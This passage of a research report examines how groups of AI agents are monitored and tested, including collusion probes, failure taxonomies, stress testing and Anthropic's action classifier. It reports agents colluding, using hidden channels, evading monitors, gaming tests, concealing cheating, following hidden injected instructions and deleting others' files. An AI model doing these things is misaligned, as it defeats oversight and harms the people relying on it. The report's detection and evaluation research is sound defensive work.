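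They recommend that future collections record twelve facts about each event, including the time, the source of the information and any approval number. The payment system would need the same information in its logs.

### Monitoring agents that know different things

With several agents, even a complete and accurate log can mislead. Suppose the approver approves invoice 17 at 10:00, but its message takes two minutes to reach the payer. At 10:01 the requester tells the payer that the invoice has been approved, and the payer relies on this claim and pays. A central log lists "approve, pay", which satisfies the rule that approval must come before payment. But the payer had not received the approval when it paid, and would have paid even if the approver had refused.

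*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) presents a way to check what an agent could have known when it made a decision. The method uses vector clocks, in which each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every agent in the group, and raises its own counter by one at each event. Each agent attaches its list to every message it sends, and the recipient compares that list with its own and keeps the higher number for each agent. An agent's counters therefore show how much of every other agent's history could have reached it.

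For simplicity, this example leaves out the requester. The approver's counter comes first in each pair:

| Time | Event | Approver's list | Payer's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Approver approves and sends the message | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 10:01 | Payer considers paying | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 10:02 | Payer receives the approval | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| 10:03 | Payer considers paying again | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |

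At 10:01 the payer's list has a zero for the approver, so no event from the approver could have reached the payer, and the monitor blocks the payment. At 10:03 the list includes the approver's first event, and the payment can go ahead. Messages also carry the latest known facts about each agent, such as the status of the approval. If two reports about the approver arrive in the wrong order, the counters show which is newer.

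In Causal Past Logic, the payer's condition could be written like this, where S means "since" and @approver means "at the approver's latest event that the payer can know of":

@approver(status ≠ withdrawn S status = approved) ∧ @approver.invoice = invoice

The condition requires that the approver has approved, that the approval has not since been withdrawn as far as the payer can know, and that the approval is for the invoice the payer is about to pay. The payer evaluates the condition itself and uses the result to decide what to do next. For example, it could ask for a new approval instead of paying. Bollig proved that this local calculation always gives the same answer as applying the logic's definition to the full history, and checked the proof in Lean.

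The logic does not solve the late withdrawal problem, because the payer can't know of a withdrawal while the message is still on its way. In Bollig's example, an agent merges new code after the required tests have passed, although a later test has already failed and the report of that failure has not reached the agent. Bollig notes that a stricter policy requires the agents to synchronise first, which the payment system does with its locked approval record. The method also makes messages longer. With 10,000 agents, each message would carry 10,000 counters as well as the latest facts.

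Agents, tools and monitors often come from different developers, a practical problem that Ferrando addresses with a system called AgenticRV. It collects events from agent frameworks, tool calls and tasks that agents delegate to other agents, converts them to a common format, and gives each monitor only the information it needs. In one example, an agent repairs a computer system after a failure. A temporal-logic monitor checks that the agent has an approval and a recent backup before the repair, while an ordinary program checks where the agent sends its report and what the report contains. In a controlled experiment, both kinds of monitor were needed to cover the chosen requirements.

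AgenticRV puts all events into one central sequence and does not reconstruct the information each agent could have had, so the 10:01 payment could cause it to give a wrong result. It can block a request to an outside agent, but it can't control what that agent does after accepting a task.

Few of these monitors have been tested on a real group of agents. AgentSpec, Agent-C and ProbGuard have results only for single agents, although Wang and colleagues suggest connecting AgentSpec to Microsoft's AutoGen framework. In the verifier-tax study, one model played all three roles, and only one of them dealt with the customer. AgenticRV's tests include its connections for delegated tasks. Causal Past Logic is meant for groups and has a working prototype, but Bollig leaves tests on realistic workflows to future work. The simpler monitor in TraceFix, which checks messages and locks against a list of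 permissions, has been tested on groups far more.

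## Experiments on detecting hidden coordination

Suppose the two agents that review the company's large invoices secretly agree to approve an inflated one. The reviewers' independence is a hyperproperty, meaning a property of a set of runs, so a monitor cannot check it from the log of a single run. Researchers have therefore looked for collusion in what agents write and in the models' internal activity as they write.

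### Why reading the messages may not be enough

Agents can coordinate without exchanging messages. Two sellers that see each other's prices may both keep them high to avoid a price war. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own. Seemingly harmless phrases in the prompts substantially affected how far prices rose, and concern about price wars was one cause of the increase.

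Reading the agents' reasoning is not enough to detect hidden coordination. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models as competing sellers. The model whose written reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. Laboratories that rely on chain-of-thought monitoring would therefore also need other evidence, such as the prices themselves.

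Agents can also use a channel that nobody watches, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, or hide information in text that looks ordinary. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two members of a team a private channel but did not tell them to collude. The teams did jobs, such as assigning software tasks, in which the researchers could calculate how each agent's result compared with its best option. With 11 of the 19 models tested, the pair gained an advantage over its teammates compared with runs without the channel. A language model that read the conversations gave clearly higher collusion scores for only two models.

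The 11 cases are weak evidence of collusion, because any increase counted as a case and chance alone would produce an increase in about half the models. Pairs instructed to put their own interests first provide better evidence that words and actions can diverge. Some of them wrote plans to collude but often chose harmless actions.

### Probes and group scores

A transcript detector is usually a language model that reads the conversation and judges whether agents are colluding. The other kind of detector uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier trained on them. Researchers record activations from agents they have labelled "colluder" or "honest", and training sets a weight for each number so that the weighted sum, which is the agent's score, tends to be high for colluders and low for honest agents.

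A monitor then has to turn several agents' scores into one verdict on the group, usually without knowing who might be colluding. Suppose four agents score 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.0. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, tested several methods, including these two:

- **Highest score:** the group's score is 3.0.
- **Split:** assuming exactly two colluders, the group's score is the mean of the top two minus the mean of the bottom two, or 2.8 − 0.2 = 2.6.

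*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) adapted a method that does not require the number of colluders in advance. For each possible number k of colluders among n agents, it takes the mean score of the k highest scorers, subtracts the mean of the rest, and divides by √(1/k + 1/(n − k)) to allow for the sizes of the two groups. Here the result is highest for two suspects (2.6, compared with 1.73 for one or three), so the method names the first two agents. With any of these methods, the monitor raises an alarm if the group's score exceeds a threshold.

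Researchers often summarise a detector's accuracy as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen collusive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### NARCBench

Rose and colleagues' benchmark, NARCBench, first appeared in April 2026. Its training material has 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, such as hiring, auditing and medical ethics. Four agents discuss a choice for three rounds and then vote. In the collusive version, two of them have secret instructions to push for a particular option, and they agree on tactics in private before the discussion. In one scenario, a hospital committee decides who gets a liver, and two members secretly favour the patient whom a major donor supports.

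Rose and colleagues trained probes on four open-weight models. On committees from fields left out of the training, the best methods reached an AUROC of 1.00 for every model. The researchers then applied the probes, without retraining, to two kinds of new environment. In a blackjack game where a player secretly passed information to a partner through ordinary table talk, the best method for each model scored 0.99 to 1.00. Across six kinds of teamwork, including code review and news writing, the best average for each model ranged from 0.72 to 0.93.

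For one model, Llama 3.1 70B, they also set the threshold to allow 1% false alarms. The best method then caught only 38% of the collusive runs in the teamwork settings. That figure is rough because 36 honest runs are too few to measure a 1% rate.

Transcript detectors had mixed results on the blackjack games. A Qwen model caught one of the 20 collusive games. Without guidance, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 40 games, including the honest ones. When given examples of this kind of cheating, it made no mistakes, so the text contained enough evidence for a reader who knew what to look for. When given examples from the committees, which the probes had been trained on, it caught 11 of the 20 collusive games and raised no false alarms.

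All these colluders had instructions to collude. Rose and colleagues also used a setting in which two agents check each other's work, but a software fault keeps them from sending enough of it for a proper check. By the researchers' count, at least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 episodes. According to a language-model judge, agents explicitly described the coordination in their explanations and reflections in only 2 of those 229. The best of the five probe methods had an AUROC of 0.728, and three were no better than guessing. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agents counted as colluding may simply have shown poor judgement, so the true number of collusive episodes may be lower.

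### An auction with private signals

*Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, August 2026) studied agents that pass internal states to each other directly, as lists of numbers that never appear in a transcript. In a simulated auction, a cartel of bidders tried to keep bids low. The researchers supplied a private signal optimised for this purpose and told the receiving agent to infer its partner's strategy from it. In three of the four model families tested, the share of low bids from cartel members rose by 56 to 63 percentage points.

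One monitor learns what harmless private messages look like and needs no examples of collusion. It checks whether a message is unusual, whether the receiver bids differently than in a matched decision without it, and whether it contains rare internal features. The monitor's average AUROC was 0.993 when both agents used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones. In auctions with 25 to 100 bidders, all running on one small model, the AUROC was at least 0.917.

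These scores probably overstate how well the monitor would work on a real platform. The first two also count collusion that agents stated openly in text. In the larger auctions, nearly all of the monitor's performance came from the comparison with a matched decision, which scored 1.000 by itself in every setting, while the check for unusual messages scored between 0.500 and 0.667. To get that comparison, a live platform would have to rerun each suspect decision with the private message blocked or replaced. The test sets were also tiny. The 0.917 comes from eight rows of data, covering two private exchanges under four conditions each.

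### Agents that refused to collude

In NARCBench's committees, all of the colluders and none of the honest agents had received an instruction to collude. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent intended to follow it. In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and private invitation, plus a note that they had decided not to take part. The two researchers ran 2,500 committee discussions based on NARCBench's scenarios and 1,476 code reviews.

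A probe trained by NARCBench's method could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that flags agents whose activations differ from the average for normal agents. A rebuilt version of it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. It also flagged 76% of agents that coordinated in private for honest reasons, compared with 19% of ordinary agents.

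A new probe, trained with refusers added as examples of honest agents, separated them from colluders perfectly. But when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' contexts and measured the activations again, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Part of the drop may have occurred because the shortened contexts were unlike anything in the training data. In similar tests on code review and with two other models, the AUROC fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80. The instruction therefore seems to account for most, but not all, of the probe's success.

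Two other flaws in an experiment can make detectors look better than they are. The first is scoring a discussion after the vote, when a rule that flags any vote for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.990, even though it detects nothing before the vote. The second is comparing a probe with transcript detectors when the public text contains little evidence, because the probe can win for that reason alone. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote, and a classifier that knew every public position caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate.

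### What probes can still detect

Some of the signal does come from the agent's decision. Mohsin and Rahman gave more agents the same instruction but told them they could choose whether to join. A probe trained to separate those that joined from those that refused can't rely on the instruction, since both groups received it. This "decision probe" could still distinguish colluders from refusers with the instruction removed (AUROC 0.73). With extra honest examples in its training data, it caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false alarm rate, but training on more agents that joined did not help.

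Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into some agents' models without mentioning it in any prompt. A probe trained on instructed colluders picked out those agents with an AUROC of 0.995, but at its original alarm threshold it flagged 21% to 28% of honest runs. The decision probe had no false alarms but flagged only 14% of the collusive runs. The test covered only ten scenarios.

Even a probe that mainly detects instructions could be useful when the operator cannot see them, for example because an attacker has hidden them in a document the agent reads.

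The evidence on collusion that arises without instructions is thin and inconsistent. Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance on recorded episodes of such collusion, while a simple word-based classifier scored 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly. The pattern was nearly the opposite in Rose and colleagues' 229 episodes, although both sets build on the same earlier study.

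Mohsin and Rahman recommend a set of controls for testing any collusion detector. A fair test should:

- include agents that refuse the instruction and agents that coordinate for honest reasons
- score all attempts, including failed ones, before the outcome is known
- repeat the measurement with the instruction removed, and with a goal that no prompt mentions
- measure how well simple clues do, since message length, message count, speaking order and group size alone gave an AUROC of 0.883 for colluders against ordinary agents
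- report the share of collusion caught at a strict false-alarm rate, using many honest runs and unfamiliar wordings and tasks.

### How many alarms would be real

The decision probe that caught 45% of attempts had an AUROC of 0.91, which sounds impressive. But most of its alarms would be false if collusion were rare. Let p be the share of group decisions that involve collusion, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is:

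pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 group decisions a year and 1 in 1,000 involves collusion. At 1% false alarms, the decision probe would flag 45 of the 100 collusive decisions and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 4.3% of its alarms would be real. Other assumptions give these results:

| Collusive decisions | False-alarm rate | Collusion caught | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
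|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 45% | 450 | 990 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 45% | 45 | 999 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 100% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 24% | 24 | 100 | 19% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 45% | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.4% |

The probe caught 24% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The true frequency of collusion is unknown, but if it were 1 in 1,000, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about ten false alarms for each real one, even if it caught every case. Lowering the false-alarm rate therefore helps more than catching the attempts the probe missed.

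Under the main assumptions, automatically blocking the decisions that the probe flagged would be a bad idea, since it would stop 22 honest decisions for every collusive one. The alarms could still help investigators decide where to look, because 45 of the 1,044 flagged decisions would be collusive, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size. But investigators would need more than the public messages to confirm many of these cases.

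Performance could also be worse in practice. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their instruction-detecting probe between committees and code review without resetting the threshold, the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. In another test, they warned the agents about the monitor and told colluders to evade it. The share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 55%, though resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

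### Who can monitor activations

A company that runs open-weight models on its own computers can record their activations, as can a laboratory that runs its own closed models. Outside evaluators can do so only if the developer gives them access. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet normally receives only its output, and so cannot run a probe.

Agent groups with several owners are even harder to monitor. If the company's approver and the bank's payer run on models from different providers, each provider can score only its own agent. Someone would have to combine the scores to judge the pair, and scores from different models are not comparable without calibration.

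## Testing groups of agents before release

A company has to run the whole group of agents on realistic work before release to find out how often they will pay the right invoices and what they will do when the accounting tool fails. It may not know either of these things even if it has a verified protocol, a gate in its payment tool and a probe for collusion.

### Common failures

A widely used list of things to look for is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They defined 14 failure modes by studying 150 traces closely. Human annotators agreed well on the labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A language model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks:

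| Category | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task description | 11.8% |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting differently from one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
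| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checking the result incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

Most of these runs used models from around the time of GPT-4o, so the shares may have changed, but bad checking still matters with newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that incorrect verification occurred in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs but only 14% of its successful ones. A tester therefore shouldn't accept the group's own statement that it has checked its work.

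The list also depends on how the agents work together. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations, as MAST defines them, do not arise when each agent has its own private context. Those three modes make up about a fifth of the failures in the table. Private contexts bring other failures, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has the skill it needs.

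Even experts often disagree about which agent caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators independently read failed traces. Their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the decisive step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They reached unanimous answers only after discussion.

### Recording and scoring a run

Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026) describe how to organise such tests in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*. At each step of a run, software records which agent acted, its role, what it did, what came back and what evidence it relied on. Programs then check the record against "contracts", which are rules with a yes-or-no answer. A step contract, such as "only the payer calls the payment tool", applies to a single step. A trace contract, such as "approval must come before payment",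 applies to the run so far.

The framework separates task failures from contract failures. If the group handles 960 of 1,000 test invoices correctly but breaks a rule on 15 of those 960, its task success rate is 96% and its safe success rate is 94.5%.

Success@k, one of the proposed metrics, could mislead a company that cares about safety because it counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a group of agents succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, its Success@5 is 99.999%, but the chance that all five attempts succeed is 59%. A company that uses agents to pay real invoices needs the second number, because it can't choose the best of five payments afterwards.

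Paduraru and colleagues also propose measuring how many runs never end and at which step the first violation occurs. They have not yet reported an experiment with the framework.

### Comparing ways of organising agents

A scenario benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them, so testers can change one thing at a time. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software repair. Across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, they kept the tools, prompts and total computation the same:

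| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Extra turns compared with one agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | None | 1.0 |
| Independent agents whose outputs are joined together | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Peers that debate | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator with workers | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator with workers that also message each other | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

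The amplification factor in the last column estimates, from the tokens in the traces, how much extra work errors cause as they spread. A value of 17.2 therefore does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks, only 1.18 times the 53.4% that single agents failed. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures of coordination, the factor no longer predicted success by itself. It is also hard to interpret, because they define it in terms of coordination failures but found none among the independent agents.

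The benefit of an orchestrator is clearer in their counts of particular errors. Agents left out facts established earlier at a rate of 24.1% when they worked independently, 11.2% when they debated each other, and 8.3% when they had an orchestrator. But letting workers message each other as well as the orchestrator raised the rate of coordination failures from 1.8% to 12.4%.

The best arrangement depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could investigate different sources in parallel, an orchestrator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a crafting game where each step depended on the one before, independent agents reduced success from 56.8% to 17.0%. A company that tests one arrangement and releases another therefore has little evidence about the one it released. The study measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether they broke rules, and its largest groups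 had nine agents.

### Simulated markets

Testers can place agents with different interests in a simulated market or organisation and observe the combined effect of their choices. For *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a market with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. If a customer wanted a certain dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating, for example, the customer's agent searched for restaurants, asked questions, received offers and paid. The score was the total value of the purchases to customers minus the prices, and a purchase that missed any requirement had no value.

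With ideal search results, the best models came close to the highest possible score. But every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. A test with one customer and one seller would not reveal this bias, which could let a business gain more by answering quickly than by improving its food or lowering its prices.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total score fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

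These models are old, and the researchers ran each experiment only five times. The agents also didn't learn from one purchase to the next, so the simulation could not show, for instance, sellers gradually discovering how to exploit the buyers.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Ordinary test runs rarely include the unlucky timing behind the late withdrawal. In stress testing, a program searches for small disturbances that make the group fail. Paduraru and colleagues give every disturbance a cost and look for the cheapest one that breaks a contract, within a fixed budget:

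cost = a × (tokens changed) + b × (faults triggered) + c × (size of changes to tool responses)

Suppose a is 0.1, b is 5 and the budget is 10. Rewriting 60 tokens of a supplier's email uses 6 units of the budget and might have no effect. Delaying the withdrawal message uses 5, and the payer pays an invoice whose approval has been withdrawn. The program saves the random seed, the tools' responses and the delay, so engineers can replay the failure after they change the system.

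The search can choose disturbances at random or use an adversary that reacts to what the group has just done. With either method, the share of attempts that cause a failure is a poor estimate of how often that failure will happen in real use. Finding no failure is also weak evidence of safety if the list of disturbances omits the real danger.

Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of the system. A tester might make the accounting tool return yesterday's approvals, write "supplier 12 needs no approval" into shared memory, or replace the approver with an agent that approves everything. The faulty approver would satisfy every rule about the order of events, so the tester would also have to submit fraudulent invoices to see whether another agent notices them.

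Paduraru and colleagues count a fault as contained if the group of agents detects it within a set number of steps, takes corrective action in time, and still produces a final output that satisfies the contracts. The containment rate is the share of injected faults that are contained, so 170 out of 200 gives a rate of 85%. But asking a person for help counts as corrective action, so a group could get a perfect rate by asking every time. Testers should therefore also report task success.

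In red-teaming, people or AI systems act as attackers. They need to attack the whole group, because one agent can pass an attack on to another. For example, even if the approver never reads suppliers' emails, the requester does, and it could repeat an instruction hidden in an email to the approver as its own advice.

Bansal and colleagues let some businesses in their market use tactics such as false awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of them. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the business that used them.

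Safety benchmarks from 2026 cover only parts of this problem. NARCBench and Colosseum are about collusion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as one part of a broad assessment of AI models.

### Agents that cheat on tests

The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that cheating on tests can make models look more capable than they are. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in one of the institute's tests cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that loopholes in tests also put models that respect the tester's intentions at a disadvantage.

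Cheating can spoil a safety test too. If the payment agents found the tester's list of fraudulent invoices, they could reject only those invoices without learning to detect fraud. Only one agent in the group would have to find the list, because it could share it with the others.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares the cheating rates of 20 models, each averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using.

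The tracker tests agents individually. If 100 agents each had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, there would be a 55% chance that at least one would cheat. The real figure could be lower, because many real tasks offer less opportunity to cheat than a test designed to detect it. It could also be higher, because an agent that discovers a way to cheat can tell the others.

### What a clean test record proves

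Suppose a group breaks a rule in a fraction p of its runs. The chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/n. For 3,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.1%. At a million runs a day, that would allow 1,000 violations daily:

| Independent test runs without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations allowed per day at a million runs |
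|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. A single violation in the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%. When ordinary software can enforce a rule, guarding against rare violations with a gate in the payment tool takes far fewer resources than three million test runs.

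These figures hold only if each run is independent of the others. Interacting agents are not independent, because they read each other's messages and change the same files. A test with 30 groups of 100 agents produces 3,000 results, but if one agent's mistake spreads to its whole group, only about 30 of those results may be independent. Thirty clean results give an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent results.

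Most cases lie somewhere in between. Let m be the number of agents in each group and ρ the correlation between the results of two agents in the same group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Statisticians estimate the number of independent results as:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Testing 3,000 agents in groups of 100, with a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes in the same group, gives about as much information as testing 144 independent agents. If no agent fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 2%. Outcomes in separate groups may also be correlated if the groups share a memory or a tool.

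Paduraru and colleagues recommend running each task with several random seeds and calculating standard confidence intervals for rates from all the runs. This treats ten attempts at one invoice as if they were attempts at ten different invoices, so the interval will often be too narrow. It is safer to treat all attempts at a task as one unit, and to do the same for all agents in a group.

### When real use differs from the test

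A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* tested four models on an impossible sorting task. The agents often rigged the scoring, even when the prompt forbade it. Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote in its reasoning about whether the situation was a test or real.

If agents recognise 90% of test runs and always behave well in those, only 300 of 3,000 clean runs provide evidence about real use, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. Groups may be better at recognising tests than single agents. If each of ten agents has an independent 10% chance of noticing a test, at least one will notice in 65% of runs, and it can tell the others.

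Some failures are too rare to see in a small group. Suppose any two agents have a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of overwriting each other's work. Five agents form 10 pairs, so a tester would wait 10,000 days on average to see one conflict. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs and would have about five conflicts a day. A one-hour test also won't reveal a problem that appears only after agents have been adding to their shared memory for two weeks.

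The system may also change after the test. Developers replace models, edit prompts and add tools, and some agents extend their own memory and tools as they work. Kim and colleagues could not test Claude Sonnet 3.7 on two of their six benchmarks because Anthropic had withdrawn it in the meantime.

Paduraru and colleagues recommend repeating a fixed set of tests after each change and measuring how many previously successful tasks now fail. If 6 of 200 do, the regression rate is 3%. Saved failures are useful for these tests, but a new model may call tools in a different order. The saved tool responses then no longer fit, and engineers have to rerun the test in a working simulation.

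### Testing in stages

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, argued in a 2025 report on risk analysis for multi-agent systems that companies should test in stages, increasing realism and exposure to harm at each stage. It also recommended combining evidence from several methods, because no single test predicts well how a group of agents will behave in real use.

The payment company could begin with a simulation, using a fake bank and invented suppliers, where it can safely do thousands of runs and introduce severe faults. It could then move to a sandbox that runs its real software on copies of its accounts. The sandbox needs strong isolation because agents can cause real damage during a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes one such case, involving Hugging Face.

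In a pilot, the group would pay real invoices under close supervision. If the payment tool allows at most 500 payments of up to €100 each, bad payments can cost the company no more than €50,000. But even if all 500 are correct and independent, the upper bound on the error rate is still 0.6%, so the company should raise the limits gradually and keep checking the payments.

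## Monitoring in use and surveys of practice

The payment company's agents still need monitoring after they have passed their tests and started to pay real invoices. AI laboratories also need to monitor agents, because their engineers work with them every day. Anthropic has published error rates for the system that reviews what its coding agent, Claude Code, is about to do.

### A second model that approves actions

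By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement in which a second model does most of this reviewing. The new mode is meant to prevent incidents like those in the company's log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

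Auto mode lets some actions through without review, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder. All riskier actions, including shell commands, web requests and launching further agents, go to a classifier. The classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage re-evaluates it with step-by-step reasoning.

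Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because attackers can hide instructions in them. As a result, the classifier can't determine where the agent got a detail. If the payer entered bank details that no person had mentioned, such a classifier could not distinguish details copied from the invoice from details the payer had made up.

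These are the error rates from March 2026:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms, but two to three times as many dangerous actions get through. The 17% figure is rough, since with 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

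Delegation makes it harder to judge what the user has permitted, because a subagent receives the orchestrator's instructions where a user's message would normally be. A task that the orchestrator invented therefore looks like a user's request. To address this, the classifier checks each task when the orchestrator hands it over, and can refuse it. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did in case it was hijacked by something it read, but at that point the classifier can only attach a warning to the results. Anthropic gives no separate error rates for these two checks, although they matter most for multi-agent systems.

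After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. Three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, stop the agent and bring in a person. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would reach the 20-refusal limit after about 5,000 harmless tool calls on average, and a long session could easily include that many.

### How well people review actions

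In August 2026, auto mode became the default for most Claude Code subscribers, and it is also the default inside Anthropic. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with evidence that people are poor reviewers. Users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Users looked harder at bigger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent showed them.

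In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task during which a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped six more commands than the classifier alone.

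So if the payment company has an employee approve hundreds of payments a day, it may satisfy "no payment before approval" every time and still get little protection. The result is weaker evidence about careful experts, though. The testers faced no consequences for mistakes in the test environment, and the dangerous commands were obvious, whereas the classifier does worst when it is unclear what the user has permitted. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

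Anthropic had a model grade user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Neither percentage applies to sessions in general, because the sample included only flagged sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people check the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

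### Reading reasoning and internal activity

A classifier that sees only actions will miss an agent whose actions all look harmless. Chain-of-thought monitoring may catch it if the agent writes down what it is planning. According to Dantas and colleagues, Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production to audit agents' reasoning for signs that their goal has changed, and to scan for prompt attacks and insecure code. On the AgentDojo benchmark, LlamaFirewall cut the share of successful attacks by 90%, to 1.75%. The rate in Meta's own traffic may differ.

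Laboratories use this kind of monitoring during training and after release. They try not to grade the reasoning itself during training, because a model penalised for incriminating reasoning might learn to leave it out and misbehave anyway, but such grading has happened by accident.

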